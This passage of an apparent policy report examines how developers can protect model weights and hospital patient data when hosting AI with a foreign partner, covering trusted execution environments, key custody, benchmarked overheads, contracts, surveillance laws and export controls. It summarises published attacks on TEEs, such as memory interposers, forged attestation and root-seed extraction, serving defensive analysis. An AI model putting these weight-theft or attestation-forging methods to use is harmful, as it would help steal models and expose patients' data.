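Language models do most of their calculations on accelerators, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. A TEE that covered only the main processor would have to send the weights to an unprotected chip.

The first solution is an accelerator with its own TEE. Ideally the accelerator would obtain the key itself, so the main processor would only pass along encrypted data. In the NVIDIA systems now on sale, a confidential virtual machine usually decrypts the data first, then encrypts it again for the GPU.

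The second is to attach an ordinary accelerator to the main processor's TEE and block all other access to it. The data travels between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach "is not airtight". Anthropic was nevertheless exploring a version of it, because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. It said it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre. On a hybrid link, that means relying on the partner, the company the TEE is supposed to keep out.

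Links between accelerators are another gap, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic left outside the scope of their 2025 paper. Just holding a model with 1 TB of weights takes at least four of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. NVIDIA's current generation, Blackwell, can encrypt the traffic between GPUs. But the partner runs the software that configures the switches between them, and Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that customers on a B300 server couldn't verify that software or the routes it had set.

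A TEE also doesn't stop customers from distilling the model from its answers, and a flaw in the software inside it could let weights out. The developer may therefore still want an egress cap and inference verification. Anthropic is considering having the loader itself limit outgoing data.

### Who should hold the keys

The hospital needs a key for stored patient files, and the developer needs a separate key for the weights. Whoever runs a key service decides which software may decrypt the data.

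| Who runs the key service | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's cloud | Easiest to set up, with built-in support for attestation | The partner could bypass the rules and decrypt everything |
| The developer | The partner can't change the rules for the weights | If it also holds the hospital's key, it could release patient files to its own software |
| The hospital | Nobody else can approve new software to open patient files | The hospital needs staff who can check attestation reports, and an outage could stop the service |
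| An independent company | Neither the developer nor the partner can change the rules alone | Intruders or a government could target that company |
| A program inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | A restart can erase the key, because many TEEs have no permanent storage of their own |

Keeping the key to the model weights with the partner's cloud is convenient but removes much of the protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could edit one rule and decrypt the model. It would be safer for the developer to run its own key service and for the hospital to hold the key to its files. A site with no connection to A would need both services in B.

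Customer-held keys give less control than the phrase suggests. The hospital can refuse to release its key the next time a server starts, but it can't take back data that a running server has already decrypted. If the partner stores the key under the hospital's name, the partner may still be able to use it.

Anthropic is exploring ways for other parties to check the trusted code and run independent key services. Cohere already relies on Intel to check attestation reports. Intel also makes some of the processors that produce those reports, so a customer who distrusts Intel gains little from the extra check.

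### What the protection costs

On current hardware, the calculations themselves hardly slow down. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting commands and data that pass between chips.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same server with protection on and off. Each command to a B200 GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection. In a simulated step that sent 181 commands separately, protection made the step take 2.4 times as long. When software bundled the commands into one, protection made the step take only 4% longer.

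| Task | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering, standard software | One B200 | 35–39% |
| Answering, tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% |
| Answering, tuned software | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Answering, tuned software | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Answering, default scheduling | One B300 | 21% |
| Answering, changed scheduling | One B300 | 9% |

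The last two rows come from Yin and Wang's test of a model with 27 billion weights. They put the remaining loss at about 1%, but the unprotected server they compared against also used the changed scheduling, which slows an unprotected server. The loss is 9% against an unprotected server at its normal settings. Their other models lost up to 27% with default scheduling.

Both teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and Yin and Wang's figures mostly come from single runs. Still, the teams agree that most of the large losses come from software that nobody has adapted. Even those losses may be barely noticeable on a lightly used service. Yin and Wang measured a loss of only 1.1% when requests arrived slowly.

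Starting a server can also take longer. A 59-gibibyte model took 287 seconds to load onto a protected B300 with the usual software, and 8.4 seconds after Yin and Wang rewrote the loading process.

### When the partner can touch the machine

AMD's design assumes that whoever physically hosts the running server will not tamper with the hardware. Asad and colleagues explain that this host is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor, which the design explicitly treats as untrusted. A partner on a hybrid link both hosts the server and runs the hypervisor.

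Since autumn 2025, researchers have shown that tampering is cheap. In each of the attacks below, they put a small device called an interposer between the memory and the rest of the server.

| Attack | Made public | Equipment | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | $50 device | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Device that records memory traffic | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory |
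| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory; NVIDIA attestation indirectly |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory |

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the Battering RAM device behaves normally at first, then redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls. Because the redirection begins only once the server is running, it gets past the start-up check AMD had added against an earlier attack of this kind. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the device, says maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

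*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attacks processors that use DDR5, the newer type of memory, so it affects the products a partner would probably use today. These processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way. If "yes" always becomes X7 and "no" always becomes Q2, someone who watches the memory can learn from repeated patterns without breaking the encryption. The researchers used such patterns to recover an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date.

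With that key, an attacker can sign a report for a TEE that doesn't exist. The team also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as its own, and ran GPU workloads with no protection while passing all the checks. In the hospital's case, the partner could send the developer a forged report and receive K in reply. The partner already has the encrypted terabyte on its disks, so nothing more would have to cross the egress meter. It could also send the hospital a forged report containing its own public key. The hospital would then encrypt its prompts with that key, which would let the partner read them.

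TEE.fail requires both control of the operating system and brief physical access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack itself takes three minutes. An outside intruder would find it hard to get both kinds of access, but a partner has them from the start.

The DDRop attack (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) prevents new data from reaching encrypted memory, so the processor reads old data and treats it as current. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor can't tell that newer data is missing. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports.

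Intel and AMD consider physical attacks to be outside their threat model, the list of attacks a product is supposed to withstand. Neither planned to issue a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. This position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the people in the data centre and worries about remote intruders, but it means the companies don't promise protection against a partner that attacks its own machines.

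The attacks work on the main processor's memory. The weights are mostly in the GPU's own memory, which is inside the same package as the chip and harder to tap. Yin and Wang say that a hardware barrier protects this memory and that the data in it isn't encrypted. But an attacker who can forge the main processor's report doesn't need to break into the GPU.

### Attestation does not show a location

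A valid attestation report shows what is running but not where. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affects a system that Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp. Attestation alone therefore can't prove that a hospital has met a duty to keep its data in B.

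Some operators have responded to TEE.fail by checking a server's location or by listing individual processors known to be in secure buildings. The developer could have its own staff record each processor's identity during installation. The partner then couldn't substitute a machine from elsewhere, but it could still attack one on the list. To prevent that, the developer would need seals, cameras or its own guards at the site, much as it would for an egress meter.

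### Attacks through software in 2026

AMD does intend SEV-SNP to withstand a malicious hypervisor, so attacks that need no physical access are more embarrassing for it. Researchers published several in 2026:

| Attack | Made public | What it allows | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | Running the attacker's code inside a protected virtual machine | Updates |
| Fabricked | April | Reading and changing protected memory, forging reports | Updates |
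| BadFuse | May | Forging reports on the first SEV-SNP processors | No action |
| Skyfall | November | Reading data from protected virtual machines | Update dated 12 August; firmware for server makers planned for November |
| Mior | November | Reading and changing protected memory, forging reports | Update dated 12 August; firmware for server makers planned for December |

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed how data is routed inside the processor during start-up, so that the security processor failed to set up its protections properly. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes another way to misdirect the same traffic. Skyfall instead reads data left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory (*SKYFALL*).

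The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* gives the dates for Skyfall and Mior. After AMD delivers its firmware, each server maker still has to release an update, and the partner has to install it. Attestation helps because its report includes the firmware version, so the developer's key service can reject old versions.

BadFuse undermines that check on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan. Each chip contains a secret called the root seed. To get the secret for firmware version v, the chip applies a hash function H to the root seed repeatedly:

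secret for version v = H applied 255 − v times to the root seed

The secret for version 27 is the root seed hashed 228 times, and the secret for version 26 is the seed hashed 229 times. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an attacker who breaks version 26 can't work out the secret for version 27. Someone with the root seed can calculate the secret for every version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from a Milan processor using only software. They first ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action, since the attack depended on the old flaw. That is a weak answer, because the versioned secrets are meant to stop a flaw in old firmware from compromising new firmware. A developer can protect itself by refusing to release keys to Milan processors.

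Some leaks remain even without a flaw of this kind. A hypervisor can observe when a virtual machine uses different parts of its memory, and *TDXRay* (2026) examines whether such signals reveal sensitive information on Intel TDX. AMD says in a notice about the research, also titled *TDXRay*, that these techniques are already known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

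A TEE still makes theft much harder, because an administrator has to exploit a flaw in the processor or fit a device to the server instead of copying a disk. This should stop most dishonest employees and remote intruders, provided the partner installs updates, but it protects much less against the partner's own management.

### RAND's five security levels

How much of this a developer needs to worry about depends on who might want the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker:

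| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND recommends SL4 or SL5 for models with dangerous capabilities. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, where available, with three assurances. The TEE must protect against physical attacks. It must generate and store the key that encrypts the weights. Its software must be fixed in advance, audited and signed, and must not leak the weights.

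Developers can meet the software requirement with enough effort. Creating the key inside the TEE is harder, because the developer must find a way to preserve it when the server restarts. Physical protection is the most difficult requirement, because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. A developer that installs these processors in a partner's building therefore doesn't meet RAND's top two levels with the hardware alone.

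For SL5, RAND also recommends employing experts to search for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights, and the attacks of 2026 suggest the experts would find some.

### Do a compute provider's insiders count?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the security the company promises for its models. In an online debate about the policy, a critic argued that Anthropic wasn't keeping this promise, because a senior executive at Amazon, which hosts Claude, could go to an inference server and tamper with the hardware to extract the unencrypted weights. The critic said no security specialist they had spoken to believed an ordinary cloud data centre could prevent this.

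Another participant asked the critic to describe a more specific threat. As they understood it, the weights ran in a locked-down TEE that received keys only when needed, inside a building designed to limit what insiders could do. They added that the same cloud companies run top-secret systems for the US government. The critic answered that those systems might well be secure enough, but that Claude appeared to run in Amazon's normal data centres.

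The critic's technical argument is stronger. In its account of its research, Anthropic says it relies on compute providers for physical security, and the attacks on memory show that a determined insider would need little equipment. But guards, cameras and background checks are also security measures, and outsiders can't see how well they work at Amazon. An executive who ordered such a theft would probably need help from several employees, any of whom could report it.

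The disagreement is also about what the policy covers. A developer might use "insider" to mean either its own employees alone or everyone with authorised access to the machines. If its standard doesn't require protection against sophisticated insiders, and the developer counts the provider's staff among them, it can meet the standard without protecting the weights from the provider.

A developer that works with a foreign partner should therefore say in its standard whether it expects to stop attacks by the partner's technicians, executives and owners. For Stargate UAE, these people would include G42's management.

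## Contracts between the partners and the laws that override them

Guards and encrypted memory do little against a partner whose management wants the weights, so the developer has to rely partly on the partner's promises. A contract can give the developer the right to see the logs, set financial penalties for misconduct, and move disputes to a forum that B's government doesn't control, but it can't stop anyone from copying the weights. These terms hold only as long as no law in either country requires something else.

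### Two contracts, three parties

The hospital usually has a contract with the developer, and the developer has a separate one with the partner. If one of the partner's technicians copies a patient's file, the hospital can sue the developer but may have no contractual claim against the partner, because the two have no contract with each other.

European data protection law deals with this by requiring many of the contract's terms. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a customer must follow the customer's documented instructions. It needs the customer's permission to hire a subcontractor, must impose the same duties on the subcontractor, and stays fully liable for what the subcontractor does. It must allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the hospital were in France, its contract with the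 developer would need all these terms.

Companies that send personal data out of the EU often add the European Commission's standard contractual clauses to their contracts. The people whose data is sent can enforce many of these clauses, although they never signed them. The company that receives the data promises to report government demands for it, to challenge demands that look unlawful, and to disclose as little as it can. Most versions of the clauses require the parties to choose the law and courts of an EU country.

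There is no comparable standard text for protecting model weights, so the developer has to negotiate those terms one by one. A partner that controls scarce electricity and chips may be in a strong position to refuse them.

### What would reveal a breach

A promise is worth little if nobody can tell when the partner breaks it. The table lists the clauses that matter most for leakage.

| Clause | What gives it force | Evidence of a breach |
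|---|---|---|
| Permitted use of prompts and answers | A list of allowed uses for each kind of data, including logs | Contact with a fictional patient planted in the files; a model that finds a planted letter unusually likely |
| Ban on distillation | The right to close accounts and claim damages | Coordinated patterns across accounts; transcripts for sale; a new model with the same peculiar errors |
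| Approval of staff access | A list of named people and the countries they work from | Session recordings, key-release records, logins by anyone not on the list |
| Subcontractors | Prior consent, with the same duties passed on | Connections from an unapproved company; a marker planted only in that company's copy |
| Audit and log rights | Log copies that the partner can't edit | Missing entries, or records that don't match their stored hashes |
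| Notice of government demands | A duty to notify before disclosing, unless the law forbids it | Unsealed court files; regular reports that stop arriving |
| Deletion | A deadline, and destruction of the decryption key | Old text in a later backup or crash dump |
| Suspension | The developer's ability to withhold keys and updates | A server that still answers after the cut-off |
| Damages | An agreed sum, or a high limit on liability | Any of the above, if it is good enough to convince a judge |
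| Choice of court | Arbitration in a third country | A lawsuit that the partner files in B instead |

A company can promise in the permitted-use clause never to train on "customer content" and still keep token counts, response times and error logs, which can reveal a diagnosis. If the contract also lets the company use data to "improve the service", the promise may cover very little. The hospital's contract should list prompts, answers, activations and logs separately, with a purpose and a time limit for each.

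Where the model owner can't see the traffic, as with GOV.UK Chat, a distillation ban has to require the hosting partner to look for suspicious patterns and keep records. The ban should also cover the partner's own conduct. Otherwise, a partner that saves the model's answers to other customers and trains another model on them could argue that it complied because it never sent a query.

A staff-access clause requiring only "authorised personnel" would have allowed the Pentagon's digital escorts to type commands for engineers in China. A clause specifying which countries staff could work from would have forced Microsoft to either disclose the arrangement or openly breach the contract.

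Many cloud contracts offer an auditor's certificate in place of an inspection. The certificate shows that an outside firm found the company's controls working over some period, but not who opened a particular letter on a particular day. The developer or the hospital needs the log itself to check that, copied to a machine outside the partner's control as each entry is written.

Deletion is the hardest promise to check, because nobody can prove that no copy exists. Courts can also suspend deletion. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, so that The New York Times could use them as evidence in its copyright lawsuit. The order included conversations that users had chosen to delete, and it lasted until late September. It didn't affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI wasn't storing their data. A hospital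 that cares about deletion should therefore try to keep its partners from storing the data at all.

Unlike most of these remedies, suspension needs no judge. A developer can stop the partner's servers from restarting by withholding keys and updates, although a server that is already running may carry on. This power worries customers. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara complained that neither Indian nor American law required this and sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its services about a week later. A hospital would want a notice period, a way to export its records, and an exception for patients already in treatment.

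### What damages can deter

Cloud contracts commonly limit each side's liability to about a year's fees. A developer that pays its partner $10 million a year for hosting could therefore recover at most about $10 million for stolen weights that may have cost hundreds of millions to train. Developers can negotiate a higher limit for breaches of confidentiality, or agree on a fixed sum in advance so that they don't have to prove what a stolen model was worth.

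Even a large sum deters only a partner that expects to pay it:

expected cost of stealing = p × r × D

The expected cost to a partner that steals the model is p × r × D, where p is the chance that the developer discovers the theft, r is the chance that it then proves its case and collects, and D is the sum agreed in the contract. If D is $1 billion, p is 10% and r is 50%, the expected cost is $50 million, and a partner that valued the model at $200 million would still gain from stealing it. Better logs that raise p to 40% would deter the partner as much as quadrupling D. They would also be easier to get, because a partner can't pay more than it has, and English courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

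The value of r depends heavily on the forum. Arbitration in London has a large advantage over a judgment from an English court because more than 170 countries, including the UAE, have joined the New York Convention, which generally obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. The exceptions include awards that local judges find contrary to their country's public policy. An arbitrator also can't send police into a data centre, so a developer that needs a drive seized immediately still has to ask B's courts.

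The formula assumes that the partner is a business weighing costs against gains. A government that wants the model as a matter of national policy may not be deterred.

### What Microsoft, OpenAI and G42 have disclosed

The most detailed publicly known example is the binding agreement between Microsoft and G42 that accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. It gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments, but neither company has published the text. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that, besides the penalties and the London arbitration, G42 would have to check who its customers were and could not let Chinese companies train models with the technology. Smith also said that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a separate locked area for the chips and weights inside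 the data centre.

These terms are stronger than most companies' promises because an arbitrator can enforce them. But outsiders don't know how large the penalties are, what counts as a breach, or whether Microsoft has ever used its rights.

OpenAI has instead published principles, in a short statement on security for the countries it works with. The company promises hardware-backed protection and says no person or organisation will get access to its systems, intellectual property or models "without our direct approval". It also says it will assess the risk before deploying each new model, because some models may be too dangerous for certain locations.

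The promised review is useful because it lets OpenAI withhold its best model without ending the partnership. OpenAI doesn't explain who conducts the review, what would make a site fail, or whether a partner government can see the result. It also doesn't define "access", which matters because a technician replacing a power supply could attach a device to the memory without a login. The statement is about protecting models and includes nothing specific about users' prompts, so a customer would need separate terms for its data in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and Oracle operate machines inside G42's building.

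In February 2026, G42 also announced a framework for monitoring the American chips in its data centres. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* describes it as an attempt to reassure Washington. The worry is that China could get advanced technology through Gulf states. A system that tracks chips might reveal that someone has moved them or rented them to a forbidden customer, but it wouldn't reveal that an administrator had copied a disk.

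Under the company's other idea, the "digital embassy", agreements between governments would keep a country's data under its own law even on servers abroad, according to MENA Tech's *Group 42 unveils digital embassies, Greenshield for portable AI sovereignty*. Greenshield, which G42's subsidiary Core42 runs, would turn the agreed rules into controls on logins, data handling and audits.

One precedent is the published 2017 treaty under which Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg. The treaty makes the premises inviolable, much like those of an embassy, so Luxembourg's police can't search them without Estonia's consent. G42 has published no equivalent text, so outsiders can't tell whether a country's data in Abu Dhabi would have this protection or only a company's assurance of it.

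A treaty between two countries also doesn't bind a third. MENA Tech reports that Core42's network includes clusters in North America and that the scheme will use Microsoft's services where appropriate. American courts have authority over both the clusters and the services.

| Arrangement | Form | Disclosed | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Binding private agreement | Penalties, London arbitration, customer checks | The text, the sums, any audit findings |
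| OpenAI for Countries | Statement of principles | Approval of access, risk review before deployment | Contracts with partners, criteria and results of reviews |
| G42's chip monitoring | Company announcement | Tight control of American chips | What a government or chip supplier can check for itself |
| G42's digital embassies | Company announcement | Agreements between governments, audit controls | The terms of those agreements |
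| Estonia in Luxembourg | Published treaty | Inviolable premises | Technical details of the site |

A hospital or a developer can rely on the second and fourth kinds of statement only after writing them into its own contract.

### Orders to hand over data

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant didn't reach data abroad. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they keep it.

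The law applies to communication services and to companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which probably includes a commercial model API. Who controls the data matters more than where it is stored. If the developer is American and its engineers can read the hospital's logs in B, an American court can order it to retrieve them. If only the partner can reach the logs, the court has to order the partner to retrieve them, and it needs jurisdiction over the partner to do so. Splitting the administrator rights therefore reduces legal exposure as well as the risk of theft.

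Under the Act, officials generally still need a judge to approve a warrant before they can get the content of messages from foreign servers. A judge can forbid the provider to tell the customer about the warrant, so notification clauses contain an exception for legal bans. The provider can ask the court to cancel an order that would make it break the law of a country with a special agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom or Australia. For other countries, it can argue that the conflict of laws should count in its favour, but the court may disagree.

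European law pushes in the opposite direction. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Providers must take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures, including contractual ones, to prevent foreign governments from getting the data in ways that conflict with European law. A foreign order normally counts only if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, a provider may comply only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

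1. The order gives reasons, is proportionate and is specific.
2. A court there can review the provider's objection.
3. That court can take into account the European interests that the data's owner has in keeping it protected.

The provider must then hand over only the minimum data and must tell the customer first, unless a criminal investigation requires secrecy. Stored model weights would usually fall under this article, provided nobody can extract personal data from them. Patient files fall under the GDPR, whose Article 48 has a similar rule about foreign court orders.

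Article 32 can't cancel an American warrant. A company with offices in both jurisdictions may have to choose which law to break, and where its executives live may affect that choice.

At a French Senate inquiry on 10 June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data held by Microsoft would never go to the American government without France's agreement. Carniaux said no, but added that this had never happened. Microsoft says it refers governments to the customer where it can and contests demands that lack a sound legal basis. Amazon said in 2025 that since it began reporting the figure in 2020, it had disclosed no business or government customer's content stored outside the United States to the American government.

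This record is decent evidence about ordinary criminal cases, where police mostly want individuals' accounts. It is weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, which use other laws and whose demands American companies are allowed to report only in broad ranges.

Providers also reply that they can hand over only what they can decrypt. That is a good answer for stored files if only the hospital has the key, but a much weaker one for inference, because the server has to read the prompt to answer it. A warrant for stored data can't produce a prompt that nobody kept, and intercepting new prompts requires a different kind of order. Zero retention and a trusted execution environment therefore protect the hospital more here than encrypted disks do.

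Some governments can go further and order a company to change its product. The CLOUD Act adds no power to make a provider decrypt data, but Britain's surveillance law allows the government to demand technical changes in secret. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to create a way into encrypted iCloud backups. Apple, which couldn't legally confirm the order, soon stopped offering that encryption to new British users. A developer facing such an order in B could respond similarly by withdrawing from the country, but leaving would be harder for the partner, which owns buildings there.

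B's government has the most direct route, since it can order the partner to give it access. China's National Intelligence Law, for example, obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. A contract can require the partner to warn the developer, but the partner will probably keep quiet if a warning could lead to prison at home and silence only to a fine in London.

### What each country lets across

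Other laws restrict what companies may send over the link in the first place. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Restricts | Leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bulk-data rule | Access to Americans' sensitive data by China, Russia and other countries of concern | Small datasets; most transfers to other countries | In force since April 2025 |
| US control on model weights | Export of the most powerful closed models | Published weights | Never enforced; formally removed on 19 November 2026 |
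| US remote-access rule | Chips for data centres that provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Smaller amounts | In force since 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| China's export list | Deployment abroad of models with restricted technology | API, website and app access | Draft; comments closed on 15 November 2026 |

**Americans' data.** The Justice Department's rule applies to datasets above a certain size, such as health data on more than 10,000 Americans or genomic data on more than 100. It bans the sale of such data to companies from a country of concern, and to companies elsewhere that are at least half owned by those companies. A cloud services contract with any of these companies is legal if the American side follows security requirements that keep the company from reading the data.

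The rule counts anonymised and encrypted records toward its threshold, so removing names doesn't bring a dataset below it. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a chatbot can reproduce the health records in its training data, and the rule prohibits knowingly licensing it to a parent company in a country of concern. A developer that fine-tunes a model on American patients' letters therefore has a legal reason to test for memorisation before it sells access.

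**Model weights.** In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The category stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

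No export category specific to model weights has replaced it. A developer that sends a terabyte of weights to Abu Dhabi may still have to meet American government conditions, but mainly those attached to the chips.

**Remote access to chips.** For years the American government held that renting out computing power wasn't an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to an official opinion of January 2009. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says in its announcement that it wants the rules for remote access to match those for physical shipment more closely.

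Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on a government scale of chip performance. NVIDIA's H100 is rated at about 15,800 points, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

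Morrison Foerster points out that the government counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. A developer and a partner that send each other overflow requests might fit this description, so the partner's Chinese customers could cause legal problems for the developer. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a partner that acquires its chips lawfully would need a licence once it rented too many of them to a Chinese company.

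Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Developers should now want a contractual right to know who else uses the building and how much. The partner's other customers may object, since their names are confidential too.

The same rule makes it harder for a foreign partner to own the machines in some countries. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, but qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. An American developer that wants to serve customers in Singapore may find it simpler to run its own site than to use a local host, which would also leave one fewer party able to take the weights.

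The Cloud Security Act, a separate bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspicious use to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). This gives the hospital another reason to read the confidentiality clause closely, since its provider could report customers' activity to a foreign government.

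On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites, apps and online software. Technology that is already public would also be exempt, and open-source exports and Chinese companies' own overseas computing centres would get simpler licences.

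China would ban some exports completely. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), these include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Global Times, a state newspaper, quotes analysts who expect little effect on ordinary trade.

The list isn't final, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the proposal. According to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Customers abroad could already use both companies' services.

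The distinction between deployment and access makes sense for protecting weights, since an API customer never receives them, but it can work against privacy. If a Chinese developer can't get a licence to install its model at a hospital's site in B, it can still offer the hospital an API that runs in China. Using that API sends patients' questions to China, where the weights remain.

The American and Chinese governments have both tended not to treat access to a service as a transfer of technology. Distillation is a problem for that view because it can transfer a model's capabilities through access that the rules don't restrict.

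### Washington's response to distillation

On 23 April 2026, two months after Anthropic's first disclosures, the White House's science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. It accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the administration promised to tell companies what it knows about the attackers, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

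The memorandum sets no penalties. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from an American think tank, criticised it for naming no enforcement powers and for leaving out the chips needed to train distilled models. The November rule covers part of that gap by restricting rented computing, although it applies to Chinese companies in general rather than specifically to those that distil models.

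The main proposal in the U.S. Congress is the House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to none. Officials would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" or sell fraudulent accounts, and would put their names on a public list. The president could freeze these companies' assets, and a committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it.

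The dispute is mostly about the definition. A model extraction attack means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model, if the querying does any one of the following:

- It gets around technical, contractual or regional restrictions or identity checks.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train another model.

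Breaking the terms of service is enough by itself to meet the bill's definition. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that these terms are private contracts that differ between companies and often change. They also forbid much conduct that poses no security threat. Maldonado would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

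The House bill's present wording could cover the hospital. Suppose the hospital pays for an American model under its real name, then trains a small local model on 50,000 of the answers for offline use. If the developer's terms forbid training any model on its outputs, the hospital has carried out a model extraction attack. The bill counts any foreign organisation that does this as an "entity of concern", even in a friendly country. Officials probably wouldn't want to sanction a hospital, but its lawyers couldn't be sure of that.

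Officials could also infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, timing and concentration on particular skills. Developers' classifiers use much the same clues, so officials could make the same mistakes about honest companies.

The definition of a model extraction attack depends on querying, so it apparently would not cover a hosting partner that copied the weights from its own disks. It might also not cover a partner that trained on answers other customers had paid for. These are among the most serious threats on a hybrid link, and the developer would have to rely on its contract or on trade-secret law to address them.

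Maldonado also wants a public summary of the evidence behind each name on the list, since much of that evidence would come from American companies that compete with the accused. Just Security sees the list and the required reports more favourably, because existing sanctions often rest on files that nobody outside government can read. Publishing such a summary with the list would address both concerns and help settle how much the Chinese developers depend on distillation.

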